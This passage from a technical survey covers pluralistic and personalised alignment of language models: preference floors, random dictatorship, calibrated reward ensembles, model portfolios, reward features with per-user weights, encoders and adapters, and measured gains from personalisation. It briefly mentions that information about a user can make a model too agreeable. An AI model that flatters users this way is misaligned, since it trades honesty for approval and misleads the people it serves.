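Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect of floors for 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Without a floor, some annotators would do worse than with coin flips, whether the developer maximised average utility, used pooled training or followed a randomly drawn annotator. Floors limited these losses, but average utility fell as the floor approached zero, by an amount the researchers do not report. A few annotators accounted for most of this drop, and everyone else would have gained if the developer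 had left one of them out. Setting floors for groups should lower average utility less, although an unusual person in a group could still lose.

Floors can also allow for a willingness to lose a little for others' benefit. In a version that Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, users have a parameter γ between 0 and 1 and accept a change if

(1 − γ) × their own loss ≤ γ × the gain in average utility

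Users 1 and 2 each lose one point in the move from X to Y, but the average rises by 2.33, so they accept the move if γ is at least 0.3. If γ were 0, they would veto any change that made them worse off.

### Following a randomly drawn user

A developer can use the random dictatorship described earlier, answering each query as a randomly drawn user would want, instead of looking for one response that protects everyone.

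The rule is strategyproof because a user's report matters only when the developer draws that user, and the model then follows the report. Lying could only lead to a worse answer for that user. The developer must fix each user's chance of selection in advance, so that nobody can raise it by changing their report.

Wojtowicz and colleagues replace this lottery with a single model, which doesn't have to copy the lottery's behaviour on every query. If utilities are weighted sums of features, a user's expected utility depends only on the average amount of each feature, so matching the lottery's averages is enough. However, a user who asks the same question twice may get two quite different kinds of answer.

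In the worst case, a random dictatorship does very badly on average utility. Take the earlier example in which 70% of users gain 1 from jokes and 30% lose 10. The rule includes jokes 70% of the time, which leaves users 0.46 worse off on average than coin flips would. Never including jokes would leave them 1.15 better off. The rule therefore can't guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible gain, so its distortion is unbounded. (The earlier guarantee for following a random annotator assumed that no utilities were negative, which isn't true when users can do worse than coin flips.)

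Real preferences seem less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices in four datasets and calculated the share of the best possible gain over coin flips that a random dictatorship would lose. The table also gives the average gap between the majority and minority shares of people on a choice, and how often the fitted weights predicted held-out choices.

| Type of choice | Majority–minority gap | Held-back choices predicted | Average utility lost |
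|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Model responses (Community Alignment) | 60 points | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 52 points | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 60.1% | 41.8% |

A gap of 60 points corresponds to an average split of 80 to 20. If everyone cared equally about every choice, the loss would be at most 100% minus the gap, or 40% for model responses. All four losses are well below this limit, so there is little sign of minorities with much more at stake than others. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because weights that predict only 60% of choices probably make people look more divided than they are. The food-donation data come from only 19 people.

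A quarter of the possible gain is still a lot to give up, and some annotators of model responses did worse under the rule than with coin flips. But when the researchers assumed that people choose almost without error, utility varied less between users under this rule than under averaging or pooled training.

### When exaggeration has no effect

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled training can be strategyproof, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues find that annotators can manipulate methods that maximise total utility. The results differ because overstating the strength of a preference helps annotators under those methods but may have no effect in pooled training.

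When β is 1, pooled training gives users the same expected utility as picking an annotator at random for each query and copying that annotator's choice. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, someone who likes jokes cannot vote for them more strongly, and would only make them rarer by voting against them. By contrast, a developer who maximises total utility tries to estimate how much each person cares, which is how an annotator with only 0.01 at stake could outweigh ten others in the bullet-point example.

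Annotators have some room to exaggerate when they choose inconsistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who gains 1 from jokes would pick them 73% of the time if honest. Always picking them would make jokes at most about 0.27 percentage points more common in a pool of 100 annotators. If everyone exaggerated this way, the result would again be a random dictatorship.

The proof assumes that the model's users face the same pairs of responses as the annotators, and that the model follows the vote shares instead of always giving the winner. In the wedding example, the developer picked a single winner from several toasts, so users could gain by ranking a strong rival below a weak one. Other voting rules in which extra support never hurts a response, such as taking the majority's choice for each pair, are also strategyproof under the proof's assumptions. This is consistent with Gibbard's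 theorem because users' preferences add up over many separate choices between two responses.

### Several reward functions instead of one

A random dictatorship requires data on what each user wants. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a small set of reward functions from anonymous votes instead. The functions have weights that add up to 1. The set, or ensemble, is pairwise calibrated if the functions disagree in the same proportions as people do. If 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, functions with a total weight of 0.6 should score the short answer higher.

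Let p be the share of people who prefer the first response in a pair, and q the total weight of the reward functions in the ensemble that score it higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs is at most ε. With a single reward function, q is always 0 or 1, so it differs from p by at least 40 percentage points when people split 60:40 on a pair.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, using the same reasoning as for an opinion poll. If the developer could draw m people at random and use each person's true reward function, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4m). Some ensemble of 25 functions therefore has a typical error of 10 points or less, however large the population.

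Although a perfectly calibrated ensemble exists, no efficient algorithm can always find one unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Halpern and colleagues instead add one reward model at a time and train it on the error left by the earlier ones. In their experiments, this gave a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

Anonymous votes do not show which preferences belong to the same person. Suppose half of users want secular answers and the rest want religious ones, half want short answers and the rest want long ones, and no comparison involves both features. An ensemble with one function for "secular and short" and another for "religious and long" could match every vote share, even if everyone who wants secular answers also wants long ones. This mismatch does little harm if the developer draws a function at random for each query, in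 proportion to the weights. It matters more if users choose one of the resulting models and keep it, because neither model would suit anyone on both features.

A calibrated ensemble may also contain functions that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove the functions that disagree with the population most often, and they bound how much this worsens calibration. The bound is loose. One setting allows an ensemble's typical error to rise from 10 points to 60. They also measure extremeness by disagreement with the population, so the method can't distinguish a harmful view from a harmless minority taste.

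Keeping reward functions separate lets developers change how they combine them without retraining the language model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses personal reward models as a jury that votes on candidate responses. The tests used simulated jurors with moral views meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries from one century chose the same response under all four voting rules in seven cases out of nine, while mixed juries did so on one question out of three. On a question about gender equality, plurality voting and instant-runoff voting favoured one response, while the Borda count and Copeland's method favoured another. Three questions and simulated jurors can't show how often this would happen in practice, but it makes sense that the voting rule matters more when voters disagree more.

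### A small portfolio of models

A few models can sometimes serve a population much better than one. In group B, models at lengths 1 and 9 would give everyone their ideal. In group A, models at lengths 2.5 and 10 would leave nobody more than 1.5 steps from their ideal, while the best single length would leave someone 4.5 steps away. The developer then has to decide which models to train.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, describe a method called PALM for users who put different weights on the same few reward functions, such as helpfulness and humour. It produces a portfolio that contains a nearly optimal model for every possible set of weights, in three steps:

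1. The developer lays out a grid of possible weights, spaced so that small weights get enough attention.
2. The developer trains a model for one point on the grid, then checks which other points it already serves well enough. Training continues only for points that no existing model is known to cover.
3. The developer removes models that the rest of the portfolio makes redundant.

The method saves work because the developer can often tell that a model is good enough without training the best one for comparison. Suppose the best achievable score is 10 for someone who cares only about helpfulness and 8 for someone who cares only about humour. For someone who weights them equally, no model can score above 9, the average of 10 and 8. If an existing model scores 8.9 on those weights, training another could raise the score by at most 0.1.

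| Task | Reward functions | Points on the grid | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

On HelpSteer, the search avoided 99.92% of the training runs that a full grid would have required. These results are much better than the method's guarantee. With d reward functions and tolerances μ and α, the guarantee limits the portfolio to

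d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d−1)

models. For two reward functions, with μ at 0.1 and α at 0.01, that is more than 550.

Evenly spaced weights don't necessarily produce different behaviour, so the choice of weights also matters. In one safety example, a model with equal weights on its two rewards gave almost the same answer as a model that used only one of them. PALM selected weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced a distinct answer. Kim and colleagues generally found smaller worst-case losses with PALM than with evenly spaced or random weights for portfolios of the same size.

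The promise of a good model for "every user" covers only users whose preferences fit the chosen reward functions. Weights can't be negative, so if one reward is for humour, no set of weights describes a person who dislikes jokes. Users also have to find the right model. Kim and colleagues suggest showing them example responses, since few people could say what weights they want.

### Letting users choose among responses

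A developer can also offer several responses to each prompt and let the user pick one. Suppose the model offers k responses and a rival offers one. The model's win rate is the chance that a randomly chosen user likes at least one of the k responses at least as much as the rival's. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) prove that the developer can train a model with a win rate of at least k/(k+1) against every rival.

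| Responses offered | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each submits one response, and a player wins if a random user likes that player's response best. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1), and no player could do better by switching to another policy. So if the developer draws k responses independently from the equilibrium policy, the chance that a user prefers a rival policy's response to all of them is at most 1/(k + 1).

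No method can guarantee more than this. For example, if users are indifferent and choose at random, the rival wins one time in k + 1 whatever the developer offers. Cai and Zheng show that the same limit applies to users with definite rankings when the number of possible responses is very large.

A guarantee of 75% compares the three responses with one rival at a time, so it doesn't mean that they satisfy 75% of users. A different quarter of users could prefer each rival, and in principle everyone might know of some response they would like better than all three. The guarantee does ensure that any response that is the favourite of more than a quarter of users appears at least some of the time.

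In group B, suppose the model draws two responses independently, each with a 60% chance of being length 1 and a 40% chance of being length 9. Both are short 36% of the time and both are long 16% of the time. A rival response of length 5 wins only with users who get no answer of the kind they want, so its win rate is 0.4 × 36% + 0.6 × 16%, or 24%. The model's win rate is therefore 76%, above the guaranteed 67%. Always offering one answer of each length would raise it to 100%. However, training a model to produce sets of responses is harder and does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

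Extra responses don't help if they are all the same. Nash learning would always choose length 1 in group B, because a majority prefers that length to any other. It wins 60% of the time against a rival at length 9, whether it offers one response or a hundred. Cai and Zheng prove that for any number of samples, there are populations in which Nash learning's win rate barely exceeds 50%.

Training a model to offer diverse responses is less effective when users don't look at all of them. If a developer trains a model for k responses but shows only j of them, the guaranteed win rate falls to j/(k+1). For a model trained to offer four responses, the guarantee is only 20% if users read just the first, compared with 50% for Nash learning. Many users also won't want to take the time to compare several long answers. Cai and Zheng suggest that the provider could use a small additional model to predict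 which response a user would pick, based on information about that user and their past conversations.

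## How a model is adapted to each user

A model that treats everyone alike must disappoint some people whenever they disagree, whether it always gives the majority's choice or varies its answers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that if the developer knows who is asking before the model answers, everyone can get the response they prefer.

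To adapt a model to each user, the developer has to find out what each person wants and get the model to act on it. The simplest methods add text about the user to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Others give each user a short list of numbers that a reward model takes as input, and the most thorough give each user their own parameters inside the network.

### Text about the user

ChatGPT stores much of its information about a user as text. Users can write custom instructions covering what ChatGPT should know about them and how they want it to respond, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT also keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, that the details it draws from past chats can change over time, and that its sources can include files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. When a request arrives,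 the software adds to the prompt whatever seems relevant, and the same language model that serves everyone else writes the answer.

Text can hold preferences that no developer anticipated, such as "never suggest a restaurant with stairs", and users can read and correct it. But a model may have the right text and still not follow it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of simulated users. The systems could often state a preference correctly when asked, yet did poorly on tasks that required acting on it. Most errors came from misunderstanding the preference, and some came from failing to retrieve or apply it. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), even capable models did worse as conversations grew longer and when users hinted at their preferences instead of stating them.

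Models also apply preferences where they don't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who asks for a gift for a cat. Stored preferences about reunions and lively events pushed the answer towards party ideas. With several stored preferences, models were about 40% worse than people at judging which ones applied. In one test, more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, so better models may not solve the problem on their own.

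A developer could instead put a user's past comparisons in the prompt and have the model infer the user's preferences from them. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons from each simulated user, and neither model predicted the user's other choices better than chance. Both models are old, and the simulated users had strange tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, so current models might do much better with real people.

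### Shared features with personal weights

A reward model can describe each user with a few numbers. Its usual form is the weighted sum that earlier sections used for averaging, except that the developer now keeps each user's weights separate:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × φ₁(x, y) + … + w_ud × φ_d(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. Each φ is a feature that a neural network calculates in the same way for everyone, and w_u is user u's list of d weights. If the features are detail and warmth, a response with 3 units of detail and 1 of warmth has a reward of 3.2 for a user with weights of 1 and 0.2, and a reward of −0.5 for a user with weights of −0.5 and 1.

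The developer learns the features from comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous identifier for the annotator who made it. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrange the comparisons in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few patterns that account for most of the table. Training starts from these patterns and adjusts the features and everyone's weights together. The method needs several people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer, so the researchers mostly used language models to simulate users.

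User identifiers matter even for learning the features. Barreto and colleagues took features from a reward model trained on pooled comparisons and fitted weights to them for each user, but the resulting models did no better than the pooled model. This could happen if opposing tastes cancel out. When half of users want short answers and half want long ones, length doesn't help predict the pooled votes, so training on those votes doesn't push the model to learn length as a feature.

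*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1. The model therefore needs a separate feature that rewards brevity to represent a user who dislikes detail, whereas with unrestricted weights it could give detail a negative weight. In either version, a preference that none of the features capture, such as the one about stairs, has no effect on the rewards.

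The developer can use a user's weights to score responses, but needs a separate method to generate them. The simplest is to have the language model write several candidates and send the user the one with the highest reward for them. This works only if one of the candidates suits the user, and each extra candidate takes more computation. Other methods use the rewards to steer the model while it writes, or train one language model for each feature and blend the models according to the user's weights.

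### Estimating a new user's weights

When somebody new arrives, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. For each comparison, let Δ be the list of differences in features between the response the user chose and the one they rejected. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the weights w that minimise

sum over comparisons of log(1 + exp(−w·Δ)) + (λ/2) × |w|²

where w·Δ is the reward difference that the weights imply. This is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty plus a charge for large weights, which keeps a perfectly consistent user's weights finite. The size of the charge depends on λ.

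The penalty on large weights pulls every weight towards zero, which amounts to assuming that an unknown user has no preferences. It makes more sense to pull the weights towards those of a typical user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, writes each user's weights as G + b_u, where G is shared by all users and b_u is the user's personal deviation, and penalises only the size of b_u.

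The table shows the difference for a single feature, detail, with λ = 1. A new user compares pairs of responses that differ by one unit of detail and always chooses the more detailed one. The figures are the estimated chance that the user will do so again.

| Choices so far | Weight pulled towards 0 | Weight pulled towards a typical user's −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 71% | 57% |
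| 10 | 84% | 78% |

If most people prefer brevity, a user who chooses a detailed response once could easily have done so by accident, so the estimate in the right-hand column still favours brevity. After three such choices, the estimate favours detail.

Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed. If a user has answered five questions about detail and none about warmth, another question about detail adds little. Shenfeld and colleagues calculate which combination of features is most uncertain given the user's answers, then generate two responses that differ mainly in that combination. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. Barreto and colleagues found about 30 comparisons sufficient without choosing the questions, but their simulated users never made mistakes. Real people would probably need more comparisons because they contradict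 themselves, as the experiment with ten ChatGPT users showed.

### Why an estimate should lean on other users

The right weight for the population average depends on how much users differ and how noisy the observations of each user are. Suppose users' ideal answer lengths have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, and each observation of a user gives their ideal length plus random noise with a variance of 16. After n observations, the noise in the average of that user's observations has a variance of 16/n.

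Let k be the weight on the user's own mean, with the remaining 1 − k on the population mean. The expected squared error across users is

4 × (1 − k)² + (16/n) × k²

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between users, and the second is the error from relying on noisy observations. The total is smallest when k = 4 / (4 + 16/n), which simplifies to n/(n + 4). The table applies this formula to a user whose observations average 9.

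| Observations | Weight on user's own mean | Estimated ideal length | Expected squared error, own mean only | Expected squared error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.44 | 0.4 |

Without personalisation, the expected squared error is 4. With one observation from the user, relying only on that user's data makes it four times as large.

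With no observations, k is 0 and the estimate is the population mean. So even with personalisation, the developer must choose a shared default for new users and people who use the model without an account.

Using population data to estimate a user's preference lowers the average error but raises the error for unusual users. After four observations, the estimate for a user with an ideal length of 10 is too low by 3 on average, and its expected squared error is 10, compared with 4 if it used only that user's data. Users close to the population mean gain the most, although the default already suited them.

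The mean also works poorly when users form separate camps. In group B, 60% of users want a length of 1 and 40% want 9. After a single observation of 7 with the same noise, the formula (with the group's variance of 15.36) gives an estimate of 5.6, which satisfies neither camp if users accept only lengths within 2 of their ideal. Working out which camp the user probably belongs to would be better. The observation raises the probability that this user wants long answers from 40% to 64%, so the model should write at length 9.

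### Inferring a user vector with an encoder

Latent-variable methods train a neural network, the encoder, to turn a user's comparisons directly into a user vector, z. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The vector is "latent" because nobody observes it and its numbers have no fixed meaning. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z, and the variance shows how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model then scores a response using its text and z.

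Both networks train together to predict users' choices, with a penalty when the distribution of z differs from a standard normal distribution. Like relying on the population, this penalty is meant to keep z near the default unless the comparisons justify moving it. For a new user, the developer runs the encoder once instead of fitting weights. Poddar and colleagues also train a policy that takes z as input, so one language model can behave differently for each user.

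The method can fail without a visible error. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model sometimes learns to ignore z. The text of the two responses is often enough to predict most choices, while z starts out noisy and carries a penalty. Training then makes z the same for everybody, so the result is equivalent to pooled training.

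Kim and Kim detect a collapsed encoder by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. A working encoder gives the two users opposite means and the same variances, while a collapsed one gives them the same vector. On a simple dataset about pets, an encoder built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model worked, but one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed.

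Their main remedy is to reward the encoder during training for producing these mirror images. The imaginary users only have to stop z from becoming the same for everyone, so it doesn't matter that few real people are like them (for example, nobody consistently prefers the answer with more mistakes). *VISTA* (2026) uses this remedy in a system that infers people's values from a few survey answers. The system then adjusts each person's vector over 100 further steps to fit their answers better, with a penalty for moving far from the encoder's estimate.

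### Variational reward factorisation

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) combine an encoder with the shared-feature formula in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They criticise earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating the estimates as exact. PRISM, a widely used dataset of people's conversations with language models, has an average of only 5.7 conversations per user.

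The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over possible positions in a space of preferences. The method then combines a user's distributions, weighting each one by 1 divided by its variance. If one distribution has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, the combined distribution has a mean of (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.25) / 1.25, or 2.8, and a variance of 0.8.

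The same space contains a small number of learned preference styles, each with its own mean and variance and its own feature in the reward formula. The user's weight on a style depends on the distance between the user's distribution and that of the style:

weight on style k is proportional to exp(−distance_k / τ)

The distance depends on differences in both the means and the standard deviations, and τ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Because all users share the same styles, a few comparisons can be enough to place a new user near a style the model learned from other users.

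When a user's styles disagree about two responses, the method moves its prediction closer to 50%. Suppose a user has equal weights on two styles, and one favours response A by 3 points while the other favours B by 1. The average gap is 1 point in favour of A, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user picks A. The variance between the styles is 4, so Lee and colleagues divide the gap by √(1 + π × 4/8), which lowers the chance to 65%.

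The method is meant to give a user with varied tastes a more uncertain estimate than a user with consistent ones, but it does not fully achieve this. The encoder processes each comparison separately, and adding a comparison always reduces the combined variance, even if it contradicts the others. For example, if two comparisons give positions of 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 5 with a variance of 0.5. The prediction may still be uncertain if 5 is about equally far from several styles. But if there is a style at 5, the method will confidently assign the user to it, even though neither comparison supports it.

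### A reward model that writes its own criteria

One person may want short answers while driving and long ones in the evening. A single set of weights can represent this only if the features depend on the situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes an evaluation before it gives a score. The developer stores a sample of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. For each new request, P-GenRM writes a short description of the user that fits the situation, derives weighted criteria, and scores the candidate responses against them.

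P-GenRM is trained in three stages:

1. It learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model, after the researchers have filtered them for quality.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the user's preferred response the higher score, and for criteria that match the user's stated preferences. The model has to infer those preferences from past choices, because many real users never state any.
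3. It practises on a growing share of difficult comparisons, with a reward only for the correct result.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues sort the written descriptions into 50 groups, which they call prototypes, to use information from other people. P-GenRM evaluates a response several times using the user's own history, then several times using the histories of similar users in the same group. The final score is the sum of the averages from the two sets of evaluations.

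The two averages always count equally, however many choices the user has made. By the reasoning behind n/(n + 4), similar users should count for less as the user's own history grows. The results also suggest that other people's preferences can supplement a user's own history but are a poor substitute for it. On data from Chatbot Arena, the model picked the user's preferred response 72.7% of the time with one evaluation from the user's own history, and 66.9% with eight evaluations from similar users alone. With sixteen evaluations from the user's history and eight from similar users, accuracy rose to 75.9%, but doubling the number of similar users lowered it to 72.6%, probably because the additional users were less similar.

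Developers can read the criteria and see why a response scored well, which they can't do with a list of weights on unnamed features. But using criteria takes more computation. The best setting requires 24 written evaluations for each request, while the shared-feature formula needs only a few multiplications per response.

### Separate parameters for each user

A developer can also change the language model itself for each user. Training a full copy per person costs far too much, so most such methods use adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a shared model that stays fixed. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) reports that an adapter typically has less than 1% as many parameters as the model.

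A common design, low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix in the model. A large matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. Two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, together have about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. When a request arrives, the server loads the user's thin matrices, called an adapter, and runs the shared model with their product added.

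Storing an adapter for each user takes far more space than storing a short list of weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an adapter with 1% as many parameters takes about 160 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million users would need about 160 terabytes. A list of 32 weights for each of those users would take 128 megabytes in total, at four bytes per weight.

Adapters can express preferences that no list of shared features covers, but they need more data. Guan and colleagues list overfitting to a small amount of personal data and loss of general abilities among the main problems. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as shared features to perform equally well. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two reward models that were more complex got worse after adapting to 50 examples from each simulated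 user, while one that adapted in a simpler way did better.

Some methods give each user their own parameters for only part of the model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) copies selected layers of a reward model for each user and updates the copies with that user's comparisons. These copies affect only the last step, after the model has processed the whole response. The prompt no longer has to include the user's history.

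Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, blend the parameters of several expert models, each trained for one reward, in different proportions for each user. The proportions are estimates of how much the user values each reward, based on the user's choices, so nothing is trained for individual users. The method also reports how uncertain the proportions are. In simulations with only 10 comparisons per user, its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time, although the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes.

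### When users are diverse enough to learn from

Methods with shared features depend on having learned the right features, which depends on who supplied the comparisons. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to establish exactly how diverse users must be for the right features to be learned. In each round, a user picks one of a few responses, and the developer refits the features and every user's weights. Kang measures regret, the reward a user would lose by receiving the fitted model's top-ranked response instead of their true favourite.

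Learning is fast if the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There is a fixed, finite set of users whose rewards follow the shared-feature formula and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses.
- The true features and weights are among the candidates that the developer considers. The candidates form a closed and bounded set, and rewards vary continuously.
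- For every user and prompt, one response is better than all others by at least a fixed margin.

The diversity condition concerns errors in the learned features. Let g be the error in a response's features. This error changes user u's reward by w_u·g, so it can't be detected from that user's choices if w_u·g is zero for every response. The condition requires the average of (w_u·g)² to stay above some positive minimum for any error large enough to change somebody's best response.

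It is enough for users' weights to span the feature space together. For example, if the features are detail and warmth, users with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet this condition because any error affects at least one user's reward. Users with weights of (1, 1) and (2, 2) don't meet it, because an error that adds a unit of detail and removes a unit of warmth changes nobody's reward.

Kang proves that fast learning is possible when the condition holds, and states that otherwise total regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. This lower bound applies to methods that keep sampling broadly from the original model's responses.

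The claim that diversity is necessary is doubtful, because the other assumptions seem to guarantee the condition. Suppose the margin is 1, and two candidate reward models disagree about whether A or B is a user's best response. One implies that the user picks A over B at least 73% of the time, and the other implies at most 27%. The user's own choices will eventually show which model is wrong, whatever other users prefer. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance also gives the fast rate under the same assumptions, without requiring diversity.

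"Fast" learning can still take many comparisons. In Kang's main simulation, ten users together made 400,000 choices, and total regret levelled off within the first half. Regret reflects only the top-ranked response, but the model in the simulation kept sampling others, so users could still receive worse answers after regret had stopped growing.

The benefit of diverse annotators is clearer for people who join later, whom the theorem does not cover. If every annotator values detail and warmth equally, training may produce a single feature that adds the two together. No weight on that feature can describe a newcomer who wants more detail and less warmth, however many questions they answer.

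Barreto and colleagues prove a related result for new users, a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound never falls to zero, even with unlimited comparisons from each. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. But learning personal weights requires at least a few comparisons from each person.

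## Measured gains and costs of personalisation

Researchers usually judge personalisation methods by how well they predict each user's choices. A method can predict choices well without improving the responses users receive. Giving a model information about a user can also make it worse, for example by making it too agreeable.

What a test can show depends on whose preferences it uses. Simulated users have known preferences, so researchers can use them to check whether a method works as designed. But simulated users are usually perfectly consistent and disagree only as much as the researchers make them, so only real people's choices can show how much a method gains in practice. Researchers can also add a synthetic user profile to a prompt and see how the answer changes. This can show that profiles cause a problem, but not how often real users run into it.

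### How much there is to gain

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. In TL;DR, real annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and the researchers used the five annotators with the most comparisons. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for users. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

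| | TL;DR | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 49% | 87% | 100% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% disagree with the majority | 27% | 16% | 98% |
| How often the majority's choice matches a given user's | 81–87% | 33–93% | 51–59% |

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of a model that treats everyone alike and the consistency of a user's own choices. The simulated users in P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match each of them only 51–59% of the time, so personalisation could add more than 40 percentage points to accuracy.

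Personalisation has much less room to improve accuracy on TL;DR. Nobody measured how consistent its annotators were, but Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%. The majority's choice matches each annotator's 81–87% of the time, so personalisation could probably gain only 3 to 9 percentage points. Almost all the methods performed about equally well on this dataset.

The room for improvement on TL;DR may be somewhat larger than this, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. If all five annotators judged every pair, the table implies that they were unanimous on 51% of pairs, split four to one on 22% and three to two on 27%. The average annotator would then be in the majority 85% of the time. But the other four annotators' votes would predict that annotator's choice only about 77% of the time, 13 points below a ceiling of 90%.

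The ceiling could also be lower, because the ten people who judged their own ChatGPT queries twice were consistent enough for only about 80% of their choices to be predictable.

### Gains from sharing data, and who gets them

When users disagreed strongly, the methods differed by up to 36%. Some personalised methods did badly too, so this figure is not the gain from personalisation over pooled training. On P-SOUPS, two personalised methods failed to learn the users' differences and didn't improve with more data. On all three datasets, a method that put three of the user's past choices in the prompt did little better than guessing. It used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so a current model might do much better.

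The best method trained a single reward model on everyone's comparisons and learned a vector for each user. It improved accuracy by up to 6% over the second-best method, which trained a separate reward model for each user.

Sharing data did not help all users equally. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. Pooled training worked badly for this user, a separate reward model worked well, and the method with the best average accuracy was only partly successful. This fits the earlier result that population data lowers the average error but raises the error for unusual users. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the shared method and might not notice which users it made worse off.

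Training a reward model on one person's tastes can also make it less accurate in general. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, and trained it further on individual users' choices. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which one response is clearly better. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The losses came from training on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, where the model had a lot to learn about each user, while training on TL;DR changed little.

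The loss on P-SOUPS makes sense, since comparisons about style don't train a reward model to keep preferring safe or correct answers. Dong and colleagues measured only the reward models, so the effect on a language model's answers could be smaller, especially if training limits how far the language model can change. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes a personalised reward model and suggests combining such models with a shared safety model that filters unsafe outputs.

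### Better predictions, similar responses

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether personalised reward models improve what a language model writes. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model steers the language model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the software picks the one with the highest value of

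log(probability of the token) + λ × (user's reward for the text so far)

where λ sets how much the reward counts. This avoids training a language model for each user.

The researchers first measured how often this combined score ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one, which they call policy accuracy. On a version of TL;DR with two simple styles of preference, methods with better reward models did not reliably have higher policy accuracy. The rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's τ) was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. A correlation of 0.31 means that the two measures agree on which of two methods is better about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

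Bose and colleagues' LoRe worked well on this dataset, with a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. The language model without any reward model reached 62–65%, and most of the other personalised methods scored below it. Personalisation can therefore improve a policy's rankings, at least when users differ in a simple way.

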